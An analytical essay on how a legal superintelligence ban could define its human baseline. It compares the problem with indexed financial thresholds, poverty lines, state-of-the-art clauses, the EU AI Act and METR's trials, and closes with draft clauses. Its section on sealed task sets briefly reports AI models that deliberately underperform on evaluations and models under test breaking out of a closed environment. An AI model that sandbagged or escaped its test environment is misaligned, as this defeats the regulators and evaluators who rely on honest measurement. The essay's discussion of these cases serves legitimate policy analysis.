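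In December 2025 the House of Representatives passed the INVEST Act, which would adjust the wealth and income tests for accredited investors for inflation every five years (Taft, *U.S. House of Representatives Passes Bill To Expand Definition of “Accredited Investor”*). The bill passed 302 to 123 and went to a Senate committee (Congressional Research Service, *The Incentivizing New Ventures and Economic Strength Through Capital Formation (INVEST) Act*, 2026). In September 2026 the SEC asked for comments on letting people qualify by passing an exam or holding a professional credential, but its announcement contains no change to the dollar amounts (SEC, 2026). An exam would test investors' knowledge directly instead of using wealth as a stand-in for it, as the dollar amounts do.

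The SEC already indexes a related test to inflation, periodically adjusting its dollar thresholds. Investment advisers may charge performance-based fees only to "qualified clients", and in June 2026 the required net worth rose from $2.2 million to $2.7 million, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Raises Threshold for ‘Qualified Client’ Status, Effective June 29, 2026* (2026).

The legal lines in these cases moved because the dollar lost purchasing power, so the cases don't show that fixed lines in law go wrong with time. A threshold of $10,000 was lower in real terms in 2023 than in 1972. An ability threshold set as an IQ score has the same fault if the law lets the test's publisher update the norms. If the law fixes the norms, more AI systems will cross the threshold only as they become more capable, much as more people would cross an indexed income threshold if their real incomes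 rose.

The cash rules also show how people respond to a known threshold. Some customers split a large deposit into smaller ones to stay below $10,000, which is a federal crime called structuring. Since 1987 banks have had to add up one person's transactions over a day. A developer that knows the legal limit may keep its system just below it, which is what a ban is meant to achieve. But it could also build one system that excels at tasks A and C and another that excels at B and D, so that neither leads on most of the basket, and sell them as a pair. The law would need a rule for adding up the abilities of systems that work together.

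### Absolute and relative poverty lines

Indexing an amount to prices preserves what it buys, but the share of people above it can still change. Even if the SEC had indexed its thresholds to prices, the share of households that qualified as accredited investors would have more than tripled, because real incomes and wealth grew. To keep the share near 1.8%, the SEC would have had to tie the thresholds to other people's incomes. Governments also choose between prices and other people's incomes when they define poverty.

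An absolute poverty line represents a fixed standard of living. Mollie Orshansky, an economist at the Social Security Administration, developed the basis for the American one in the early 1960s by multiplying the cost of a basic diet by three. She chose three because a 1955 survey had found that families spent about a third of their income on food. The government still uses thresholds derived from hers and raises them with the CPI. Americans now spend roughly 11% of their disposable income on food, so the multiplier reflects a budget that few families have. The poverty line, which helps decide who can get public benefits, therefore has the same weakness as a price index with old weights.

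A relative poverty line moves with other people's incomes. The European Union and Britain commonly set it at 60% of current median income. If everyone's real income doubled, absolute poverty would fall sharply and relative poverty would stay the same. In Britain, relative child poverty dropped in 2010–11 mainly because median income had fallen by about 3% after the financial crisis, which lowered the line. Few of the families who left the official count were better off. The reverse happens when experts lose skill and the lower human baseline makes an AI system illegal, even though the system itself has not improved.

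Fixed and moving poverty lines follow from different ideas of what is bad about poverty. People who think the harm is hunger and cold want a fixed line, while those who think it is exclusion from ordinary life want one that moves, because taking part costs more as others get richer. For example, people now need an internet connection to take part, which they did not in 1980.

People disagree in the same way about whether a superintelligence ban should depend on a system's own ability or on its lead over its supervisors. But statisticians can calculate 60% of the median income from a survey, whereas "exceeds humans" does not specify a percentage or the group whose median would count.

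### Abilities have no common unit

The comparison with prices fails in one important respect, because abilities, unlike prices, have no common unit. If bread goes from $2 to $3, its price has risen by half whether someone counts in dollars or cents.

Suppose that people get 80 out of 100 questions right on a test and an AI system gets 96. The system has 1.2 times as many correct answers, but people make five times as many mistakes, 20 compared with 4. Under a ban on systems that exceed people by a factor of 1.5, the system is legal if the law counts correct answers and illegal if it counts mistakes. An average of such ratios over many tasks, like a price index's average of price ratios over many goods, therefore depends on how the tester chose to score each task.

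The A, B and C example avoids this difficulty because it records only who is ahead on each task, which stays the same under any scoring method that ranks the two sides in the same order. But it counts a narrow win the same as an overwhelming one. A law using this approach could not require a large margin unless it also fixed the scoring method for every task. Computing power does have a unit of measurement, which is part of its appeal as a legal threshold.

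The weights are a problem for the same reason. Statisticians can look up how many dollars households spend on coffee and on everything else. The nearest equivalent for tasks is the wages people earn from them, which are also in dollars. But if AI does task A cheaply, employers pay people less for it, and A's weight falls even if people spend as many hours on it as before. Weighting tasks by wages would therefore shift present-day weights further towards the tasks AI does badly.

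## Clauses that refer to the state of the art

Legislators can also follow changing technology without calculating an index. Laws on data security, product safety, nuclear power and pollution require people to act in line with "the state of the art", "existing scientific knowledge" or "the best available technology", and leave a company, regulator or court to work out what that means at the time. Like an undated human baseline, these clauses refer to facts that change, and judges have applied some of them for fifty years.

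### Data security under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law. Its Article 32, *Security of processing*, requires organizations that handle personal data to protect it with measures appropriate to the risk, "taking into account the state of the art" and the cost. The article mentions encryption but doesn't require a particular method. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, relates "state of the art" to the most recent stage of technological development, and warns that an organization can't comply just by completing a fixed checklist.

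The organization first judges what is current, and a data protection authority or court may later disagree. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a break-in does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organization must prove its measures were appropriate.

The duty continues as long as the organization holds the data. Suppose a company protected its customers' passwords in 2018 with a method that experts then accepted, and researchers broke the method in 2024. The company did nothing wrong in 2018, but it breaks the law if it keeps using the method for long after 2024.

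Something similar happened to System 1 in the earlier example, when experts lost skill and the legal line fell below the system's score. But the passwords are less safe now that attackers can read them, so here the outside change increases the danger the law addresses.

### The development-risk defence

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, including software, without proof of fault. It covers products that go on sale after 8 December 2026. Under what lawyers call the development-risk defence, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

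In 1997, the Court of Justice interpreted an almost identical defence in the previous directive. It held that the test is the most advanced knowledge available, provided that knowledge was accessible, regardless of what the manufacturer knew or what its competitors usually did. The court's adviser, Giuseppe Tesauro, gave the example of a study that a researcher in Manchuria publishes in Chinese in a local journal, which a European manufacturer could not reasonably be expected to find.

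For a toaster, the relevant time is the day it goes on the market, but for software it can extend much later, because the defence also refers to the period when the product was within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, whether or not it does. The most natural reading is that a company that can still update its product has to keep up with new knowledge about defects. But a better product on the market doesn't, on its own, make an older one defective. The standard is therefore what people know about the product's dangers, not how good its rivals are.

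A superintelligence law could use the same distinction to decide which date applies to an existing system. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can test it again, limit it or switch it off, so it is reasonable to judge the model by current knowledge. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download can't recall the copies. Judging that model by what was known at its release would be fair to the developer, but the law could not then address a danger discovered later. European governments face a similar choice with products. They may keep existing national rules that deny manufacturers the defence, and may introduce new ones for specific types of product if the public interest justifies it.

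### The Kalkar decision on nuclear safety

German law has several standard phrases for how current a safety measure must be, and the Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) explains how three of them differ.

| Phrase | What it refers to | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| generally recognized technical rules | what most practising engineers accept | lags behind new technology |
| state of the art | advanced methods, even without general acceptance | courts have to choose between experts |
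| existing scientific knowledge and technology | the latest research, even if engineers can't yet act on it | hardest to establish |

The Atomic Energy Act uses the most demanding phrase. Section 7 allows a power station to be licensed only if the operator takes every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. If science shows that a precaution is necessary but engineers can't yet build it, the authority must refuse the licence.

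The case began when the owner of a farm within a mile of a planned reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border, sued to have the reactor's construction permit revoked. The reactor was a fast breeder, a type that produces plutonium as it runs. The regional administrative court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology, and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

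The Constitutional Court upheld the Act. It held that parliament had to make the fundamental decision to allow nuclear power, and had done so, but could leave the details of safety to the licensing authority. It considered the executive better equipped than parliament to keep adjusting safety measures to new findings. The judges thought rigid rules would be "regression at the expense of safety", because such rules would hold back both technical development and protection. They accepted that this would leave some legal uncertainty, at least where parliament would otherwise have to pass impractical rules or none.

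The judges attached conditions to this freedom. The authority could accept a small remaining risk, but the worse the possible consequences of an accident, the less likely the accident had to be. Parliament might also have to reconsider its original decision if unforeseen developments called it into question.

The best legal argument for a moving standard is that lawmakers cannot list every danger in advance. Nobody in 2026 can list every AI ability that might turn out to be dangerous, just as nobody in 1978 could list every way a reactor might fail. If researchers find that a system scoring 130 can do something catastrophic, a limit fixed at 150 is too high, and a law that referred to current knowledge would let a regulator act without waiting for a vote. This argument supports updating the limit as scientists learn more about the dangers, but it does not support updating it to match the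 scores of people using better software.

The uncertainty that the judges accepted was also easier to tolerate than uncertainty about a crime. Someone who wants to build a reactor asks the authority first, and a wrong guess about the standard leads to a refusal instead of a prison sentence. A refusal can still be expensive. The builders finished the Kalkar reactor in the 1980s at a cost of about seven billion marks, but the state government never let it operate.

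### Best available technology and one-way ratchets

American pollution laws turn a moving reference into fixed numbers. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, the Environmental Protection Agency studies an industry and identifies the best available technology that its plants can afford. It then calculates how much pollution a plant with that technology would still discharge. That amount becomes the limit for all similar plants, whatever equipment they use. Each plant's permit states the limit and lasts for up to five years. The Act provides prison terms for knowingly violating a permit, but the operator can look up the limit beforehand.

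The Clean Air Act uses a much more precise reference group than "human." For toxic air pollutants, the limit for a new plant must be at least as strict as what the best-controlled similar plant achieves in practice. For existing plants in larger industries, the limit must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12%. A regulator can find these plants and measure their emissions.

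Congress also protected existing plants from some later standards. New-source standards under the Clean Air Act apply only to plants whose construction or modification began after EPA proposed the standard. Under the Clean Water Act, a new plant that meets the standards in force when it was built is exempt from stricter standards of that kind for up to ten years.

This method's weakness is that the numbers go out of date if EPA doesn't revise them. The Clean Water Act calls for a review at least every five years, but EPA wrote discharge limits for power stations in 1982 and did not revise them until 2015. Even then, it named storage ponds, an old technology, as the best available for some of the wastewater. In *Southwestern Electric Power Co. v. EPA* (2019), a federal appeals court struck down that part of the rule and criticized EPA for presenting an outdated technology as the best available.

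Some pollution rules can become stricter but not looser, which lawyers call "anti-backsliding". Since 1987 the Clean Water Act has generally prevented a renewed permit from having a weaker limit than the old one. If a permit writer sets a limit for one plant and EPA later publishes a weaker national limit, the plant usually has to keep the stricter one. Under a comparable rule in the Clean Air Act, if EPA relaxes a national air-quality standard, areas that had not met the old standard must keep controls at least as strict as before.

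The rule against weakening water permits has exceptions, for example if the operator has substantially altered the plant, if new information would have justified a weaker limit at the time, or if the permit writer made a technical mistake. Without these exceptions, a mistaken limit could stay in force indefinitely. If limits can only be tightened, a regulator also has a reason to start with a weak one, since it can tighten the limit later but can't easily loosen a strict one.

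### The AI Act's comparison with the most advanced models

The EU's AI Act has the closest existing equivalent to a moving baseline in a superintelligence law, though it compares AI models with other AI models rather than with people. The Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. These companies must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission enforces these duties, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or require it to withdraw a model, according to *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

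A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because evaluators can't easily compare every model, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. This threshold is fixed, whereas the standard in the definition rises as the most advanced models improve.

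The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) support this reading. The Commission expects the level of high-impact capabilities to change as models improve, and does not regard it as "a fixed level of capabilities". The guidelines don't bind courts, and only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act, but the Commission enforces it according to them.

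A model can therefore be as dangerous as before without matching the leading models. The example below uses invented scores on a test of a dangerous ability, such as finding security flaws.

1. In 2026 a company releases Model X, which took 2 × 10^25 operations to train. It scores 80, as high as any other model, so it has high-impact capabilities.
2. By 2028 the leading models score 160. Model X still scores 80, and a criminal can do as much harm with it as in 2026.
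3. Another company then trains Model Y, which also scores 80 and also took 2 × 10^25 operations. The company has to notify the Commission because the model is above the threshold.
4. The company submits test results showing that Model Y is far behind the leaders. If the Commission accepts them, the extra duties end.

The Commission judges a model at the time of notification, so it compares Model Y with the models of 2028. The outcome for Model X is less clear, because the Commission's guidance on classification does not automatically release a model already in the class, but the developer could argue that the model no longer fits the definition. Either two equally dangerous models have different duties because of their dates, or neither has those duties.

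Under the Act, the Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are "equivalent" to high-impact capabilities, using a list of criteria that includes the number of users. It could therefore keep a widely used model in the class after the model's abilities fell behind. But a model that fell behind and had few users would be hard to designate, because the standard of equivalence refers back to the most advanced models. After six months, a developer can also ask the Commission to reassess a designation if there are new reasons to do so.

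Legal scholars and the Commission disagree about whether safeguards can also take a model out of the class. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, so an advanced model with near-perfect guardrails might not qualify. The Commission does not exempt models because of their safeguards, since a model with safeguards still has risks that its developer must keep managing. On either view, as far as classification is concerned, a company gains more by falling behind its competitors than by making a leading model safer.

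There is a case for dropping the extra duties on older models. Users and the authorities have had time to learn what these models can do, while the newest ones may have abilities that nobody has yet discovered. The duties are also expensive, and regulators have limited staff. The Aspen Digital handbook by Cavello and colleagues describes computation thresholds as a way to capture specific major AI companies, much like the 45 million monthly users that bring an online platform under the strictest EU rules. A relative definition works well for supervising the leading companies, but it does not suit a law against a dangerous level of ability, for which a model's rank is irrelevant.

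### Changing the AI Act's threshold

The Commission has to amend the computation threshold when necessary for it "to reflect the state of the art", taking account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware. It can do this without a new law. But the aim could justify moving the number in either direction. Suppose that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, and that the leading companies triple the computation they use. After two years:

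- a model with the ability of a 10^25 model from the first year needs only about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, so a threshold meant to track a constant danger should fall to that level;
- a model that keeps up with the leaders needs about 9 × 10^25, so a threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models should rise to that level.

After two years, one threshold would be about 81 times the other. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the higher threshold fits its definition better.

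In August 2025 MLex, a news service on regulation, reported that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to ease the burden on their companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and giving companies a way to rebut the presumption. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for 2026 but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, which could help it find dangerous models below the threshold.

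By April the Commission had still not committed to an update. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that adapting the rules was in tension with keeping them predictable. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but the text consolidated on 27 July, shown on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, still sets the threshold at 10^25. The fixed number therefore continues to cover models that the moving definition would exclude, until their developers rebut the presumption.

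The article does not prevent the Commission from raising the number. To do so, the Commission only has to find that the change is necessary to keep up with the state of the art, whereas American water law requires a regulator to justify a weaker permit under a listed exception.

### The review duty in California's SB 53

California's SB 53 uses fixed definitions with a yearly review. The law, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether and how to update these definitions, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

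A recommendation changes nothing until the legislature acts on it. Developers can rely on the published numbers in the meantime, and a developer can't become guilty because its competitors moved ahead or its users improved. The review could also lead to a different kind of test, since a new number may not fix a test that no longer fits the technology. In their handbook, Cavello and colleagues recall that early American telecommunications rules assumed circuit-switched telephone calls, so regulators struggled to classify data networks when they appeared.

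A required review does not guarantee an update: American law requires the Securities and Exchange Commission to review its definition of an accredited investor every four years, yet the income thresholds are still those of the 1980s. In a superintelligence ban, failing to update the line does less harm if it was set low enough to begin with, because the ban stays in place. If the line was set too high, or if scientists discover a danger below it, an annual report allows a much slower response than the power German nuclear regulators have to act on new knowledge.

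### Rising references in duties and bans

The clauses differ in which date counts, who decides what is current, and what happens when technology improves. The last row shows a superintelligence ban that compares AI with people who may use AI tools.

| Law | Date that counts | Who decides | Effect of better technology or knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 32 | any time the organization handles the data | the organization, then an authority or court | stricter duty |
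| EU product liability defence | release, or the period of the manufacturer's control | a court, on the manufacturer's evidence | narrower defence |
| German Atomic Energy Act | the licensing decision | the licensing authority | stricter conditions |
| US Clean Water Act | issue or renewal of the permit | EPA and the permit writer | stricter limit once EPA revises it |
| EU AI Act | notification | the Commission | models that fall behind can leave |
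| SB 53 | the current text of the law | the legislature | none until a vote |
| Ban with an AI-assisted baseline | the day the court or regulator applies it | a court or regulator | looser ban |

Most of these laws set a minimum. In simplified form, they require a company to protect its data at least as well as the state of the art. A superintelligence ban sets a maximum. With a margin of 1.5, for example, it allows systems that score up to 1.5 times the human baseline. Better technology raises both the state of the art and the human baseline, which makes the minimum harder to meet but the maximum easier to stay under. If drafters borrowed "state of the art" wording to define the human baseline, the ban would therefore loosen as technology improved, the reverse of the wording's usual effect.

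A supporter of a moving baseline could object that safety law also becomes more permissive as technology improves. A nuclear regulator may license a reactor design that it would have refused before engineers invented a certain safety valve. The required level of safety stays the same, but more designs can meet it. The earlier argument about defenders with better software has the same form.

The objection is right that a moving standard need not always tighten. But the reactor gets its licence only if the operator installs the valve, whereas an AI-assisted baseline would rise even if no hospital or power company had installed the new software. To match the nuclear rule, a superintelligence law would have to require the developer to show that particular safeguards are in place and work against the system in question. Such a licensing rule would need no human baseline.

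An anti-backsliding rule could keep a moving baseline from loosening a ban by letting the line fall when new measurements justified it but never rise without a vote. However, human scores can fall for reasons unrelated to danger. If the line fell from 150 to 120 because unaided experts were out of practice, it would stay there even after they recovered. One badly recruited group of contestants could have the same effect. Over many years of testing, the line would settle at the lowest recorded result.

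A ratchet would work better if it were tied to findings about danger rather than measurements of people. The statute could set a line and let a regulator lower it after finding, on published evidence, that systems below it could cause catastrophic harm. The statute would also need to let the regulator correct technical mistakes, as the Clean Water Act does, and give developers of existing systems notice and time to comply.

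## Measuring a past baseline and using two at once

A legal threshold of 150 depends on somebody having tested unaided experts and found that they score 100. If a statute uses a 2026 baseline, a regulator can run that test in 2026. If nobody does, a court in 2032 will have to work out what unaided experts could do six years earlier, and by then few experts may be willing to work without AI. METR, the nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has already run into this problem.

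### METR's trials with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who contribute to large open-source projects, whose code is public. The programmers listed 246 real tasks that their projects needed, averaging two hours each, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they usually recorded their screens.

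The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the programmers believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%. The result applies to the tools of early 2025, and Becker and colleagues warned that later models might speed up the same people.

For a human baseline, the useful half of the trial is the tasks done without AI. The rules for those tasks banned all generative AI tools, including code completion that relies on a language model, but allowed search engines, some of which use AI.

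METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026 it announced, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), that the new data gave an unreliable signal. More programmers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR (2026) that they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

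In the raw results, returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the missing people and tasks were those AI was expected to help most. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the trial method "now unreliable".

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off, so a regulator could recruit some of them by paying more. But the pay needed may rise. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR treats that answer as weak evidence. It also says trials may become more expensive as doing tasks without AI takes more and more extra effort.

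A regulator would choose the tasks, so contestants could not hold back the ones they disliked, but they could still refuse to take part. Suppose the legal line is 1.5 times the average expert score, and 60 of 100 invited experts agree to work without AI and score 100 on average. Their scores put the line at 150. If the other 40 are out of practice and would have scored 80, the true average is 92 and the line should be 138. If the 40 are the busiest and best people in the field and would have scored 120, the true average is 108 and the line should be 162. A system that scores 140 is illegal on the first assumption and legal on the second, and the regulator has no scores from the 40 to show which is right.

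### Archived human scores

The simplest way round the refusals is to test people now and keep the results. A later court will need to know what the test measured as well as the average score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, developed with 23 experts. It says a developer that uses a human baseline should describe the people, how it recruited them, how it got them to perform well, their scores, and any differences from the test the AI took. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison.

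AI companies' current reports do not always describe the human baseline in enough detail. McCaslin and colleagues note that some companies claim scores above the human average without stating how expert the humans were. An expert interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) could not tell from companies' reports whether participants had a day or a week for a task.

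The record of which tools people could use is just as easy to lose. *AwarenessBench* (2026) reports tests on 36 people: 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers. They could use pen and paper, calculators and translation software, but not search engines or chatbots. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also reports a "human baseline", from 420 online workers who could use AI tools to look up information as long as they didn't rely on AI exclusively. A judge in 2036 who had only the averages would take both as measures of what people could do in 2026, although only the first group had to work without chatbots.

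An archive also stops being useful once AI systems get nearly full marks. METR timed human contractors on a set of tasks, most of which took eight hours or less, and uses those times to estimate how long a task AI can handle. By early 2026 the best models could complete nearly all the tasks, even in an expanded set. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes AI models rapidly overtaking expert baselines. If experts score 100 on a test with a maximum of 120, no system can reach a threshold of 150, however capable it is. As with the drawn chess games, the remedy is to use tasks that nobody can finish and score partial progress.

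### Sealed task sets

Later systems have to attempt the same tasks as the people of 2026, so the tasks need to stay out of AI training data. Public tests end up in that data. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers showed models a few examples from a test and let them continue the text. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, along with their solutions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out 9%.

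*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) lists five ways answers can reach a system, and keeping the test set private blocks only one of them. The examples below apply this list to tasks that a regulator seals in 2026.

| How the answer reaches the system | Example | Does sealing the tasks prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The task enters the training data | someone posts the questions online | yes, if the seal holds |
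| The material behind the task enters the training data | a medical question comes from a published case report | no |
| Later events reveal the answer | a scientist solves an open problem in 2029 and publishes the solution | no |
| The system has practised the same pattern | a new mathematics problem follows an old template | no |
| The system finds the answer during the test | it searches the web or the test computer | no |

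The third route is the worst for a fixed-date baseline. Testers normally avoid it by using questions that were still open when the system's training data ended, but a 2036 system will have trained on ten more years of science than the people who took the test. Blocking the last route requires a closed computer environment, and Angulo and colleagues point out that models under test broke out of one in July 2026.

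They also checked 41 documents that report AI test results, and none addressed all five routes. Their two coders often disagreed about when a category applied, so the list is not yet a reliable checklist for a court.

A ban also gives companies a reason to want low test scores, rather than the high scores they want for advertising. If test tasks leaked into the training data by accident, the system would look more capable than it is, so developers would have a reason to keep the tasks out. But a developer who knew the tasks could train the system to fail them. The system might also underperform on its own. METR warns in its progress report that capable models may moderate their performance on evaluations, and it has improved its automated monitors to catch deliberate underperformance.

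Each test can reveal the sealed questions, since a developer that runs the model on its own computers receives them. A regulator could prepare several sets in 2026, test people on all of them and use each set once. It could publish another set with its human scores so that developers know roughly where the threshold is.

If the sets run out, the regulator can link a new one to the old by giving both to the same people, as psychologists do to compare two editions of an IQ test. Suppose that experts in 2034 score 80 on an old set and 72 on a new one. Their score is a tenth lower on the new set, so the 2026 score of 100 corresponds to 90 there, and the line becomes 135. This works even if the 2034 experts are less skilled than those of 2026, as long as their lost skills lower both scores by the same proportion. That is doubtful if the new set covers tasks that people had long since handed to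 AI.

### Recruited control groups and statistical adjustment

A regulator without an archive would have to recruit people later and keep AI away from them. This is difficult with cheap online recruitment. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 paid participants about drones and privacy. They suspected AI use in under 10% of responses on the recruitment platform Prolific and over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They found no sign of it among 50 Prolific participants they had asked not to use AI. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use but also lowered the quality of the answers. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI.

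Politely asking crowdworkers not to use language models does not always work so well. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites an experiment in which up to 24% used one anyway. Many researchers may also miss AI-generated answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers reported seeing AI-generated ones. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that less experienced researchers had overlooked some.

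Specialists in a supervised room are easier to control. The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest locked-down laptops, blocked websites, separate schedules for people with and without AI, and an "amnesty" after the test in which participants can admit to cheating without penalty. Paying contestants for high scores gives them a reason both to try hard and to cheat.

Supervising a control group can't make its members equivalent to people of the reference date. Someone who finished training at 27 in 2022, just before ChatGPT, will be 65 in 2060. Long before then, most of that generation will have worked with AI for decades, and some may have lost skill, although the evidence on experienced professionals is mixed. A control group in 2040 would therefore measure what people of 2040 can do without AI, even if they were given the tools of 2021.

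Statisticians can correct for some of the missing people. Suppose half of all specialists in a field use AI every day, but only a fifth of the volunteers do. The daily users among the volunteers score 80 without AI and the others score 100. The plain average is 96, which puts the line at 144. If the regulator weights each group by its share of the field, the average falls to 90 and the line to 135, so a system scoring 140 becomes illegal.

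The correction assumes that the daily users who volunteered are like those who stayed away. METR's experience suggests that they are not, since the programmers who refused had the highest expectations of AI. A more cautious method makes weaker assumptions and gives a wider range. In the earlier example, a regulator might assume only that the 40 of 100 experts who refused would have scored between 60 and 120. The average is then between 84 and 108, and the line is between 126 and 162. A criminal court that gave the defendant the benefit of the doubt would have to use 162. Paskov's interviewees regard analysis after the event as a supplement to good design, not a replacement.

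### What the guidance recommends as a baseline

Recent guidance on these trials helps researchers more with running them than with choosing a baseline date. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contains 33 guidelines, including rules on monitoring AI use and recording which model version people had. Its introduction notes that many capability thresholds refer to human ability without specifying whether the humans have AI. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves studies.

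NAAIMES (2026), guidance published on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, describes studies of AI's benefit to users as comparisons with a "status quo", such as the internet. The status quo changes, so this is a moving baseline unless the researcher fixes its date. Paskov and colleagues ask researchers to state the reference point and match it to the decision that depends on the result. They warn that an old baseline may no longer resemble the conditions people work in, while an updated one can hide gradual change, which one interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem. Pauly described the same problem in fisheries. Officials in public health and climate science have faced the same choice and deliberately keep an old reference.

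### Growth charts and climate normals

Doctors in the United States judge children's weight with growth charts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A child between 2 and 19 counts as obese if their body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height, is at or above the 95th percentile for their age and sex. That percentile is calculated from a past population. For children aged six and over, the CDC's 2000 charts use national surveys from 1963 to 1980. The agency had a newer survey, from 1988 to 1994, but left out this age group's weights because the children had become heavier and including them would have raised the percentile lines.

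By this definition, about 5% of American children and teenagers were obese in the early 1970s and nearly 20% in the years just before the pandemic. If the CDC redrew the charts from each new survey, the rate would always be 5%, however much children's weight rose, because 5% of any population is above its own 95th percentile.

The old surveys included so few very heavy children that the charts could not track a child far above the 95th percentile. In 2022 the CDC used more recent data from children with obesity to add higher percentiles, and left the 95th where it was. Similarly, when AI systems become too capable for a 2026 task set to measure, a regulator could add harder tasks without moving the threshold.

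The comparison is imperfect because a nurse can weigh a child today the same way as in 1970, while test questions can leak into an AI system's training data. The CDC's line, based on the old population, keeps the count of obese children comparable over time, but doctors need other evidence to know where harm begins and how much risk a given weight brings.

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, uses both a moving reference and a fixed one. A climate normal is a 30-year average of conditions such as temperature and rainfall. In 2015 the WMO's congress decided to update the standard normals every ten years, so the current ones cover 1991 to 2020. It also kept 1961 to 1990 as the fixed reference period for tracking long-term climate change, to be replaced only if there is a compelling scientific reason.

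A power company planning for next winter needs recent averages, because the winters of the 1960s are a poor guide to the next one. But someone measuring global warming needs a fixed reference period. Average global temperature was about half a degree Celsius higher in 1991–2020 than in 1961–1990, so the same year can correctly be called 0.6 degrees above the recent average and about 1.1 degrees above the older one.

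Climatologists can easily change the reference period because they keep the underlying readings and can recalculate. A regulator that kept every contestant's full answers, not just the average scores, could likewise re-mark them if it later found a fault in the scoring.

A superintelligence law could also use a fixed baseline for its ban and the current skills and tools of a developer's own staff as the baseline for its supervision rule.

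### Six clauses and three cases

The clauses below are for a ban with a margin of 1.5. "Scheduled tasks" are tasks that a regulator selects and seals under the statute, and "specialists" are people who meet a description in the statute.

1. Fixed date: No person may operate an AI system that scores more than 1.5 times as high on the scheduled tasks as specialists working without AI tools scored in the regulator's 2026 tests.
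2. Present-day unaided people: No person may operate an AI system that scores more than 1.5 times as high on the scheduled tasks as specialists working without AI tools scored in the regulator's latest annual tests.
3. Present-day AI-assisted people: No person may operate an AI system that scores more than 1.5 times as high on the scheduled tasks as specialists scored in the latest annual tests with any AI tools then on public sale, except the system itself.
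4. The stricter of two baselines: No person may operate an AI system that scores more than 1.5 times as high on the scheduled tasks as specialists working without AI tools scored in the 2026 tests or in the latest annual tests, whichever score is lower.
5. Fixed date with scheduled review: No person may operate an AI system that scores above the line in clause 1, or above any line that the legislature enacts in its place after a public report that the regulator must deliver every two years.
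6. Dangerous ability: No person may operate an AI system that a licensed evaluator has found able to carry out an attack listed in the schedule without meaningful human control.

The fourth clause uses the lower of two scores, both from people working without AI tools. If the second group were allowed AI tools, it would nearly always outscore the unaided specialists of 2026, so the clause would nearly always set the same threshold as the first. With AI tools allowed, using the higher score instead would make the threshold rise as the tools improved.

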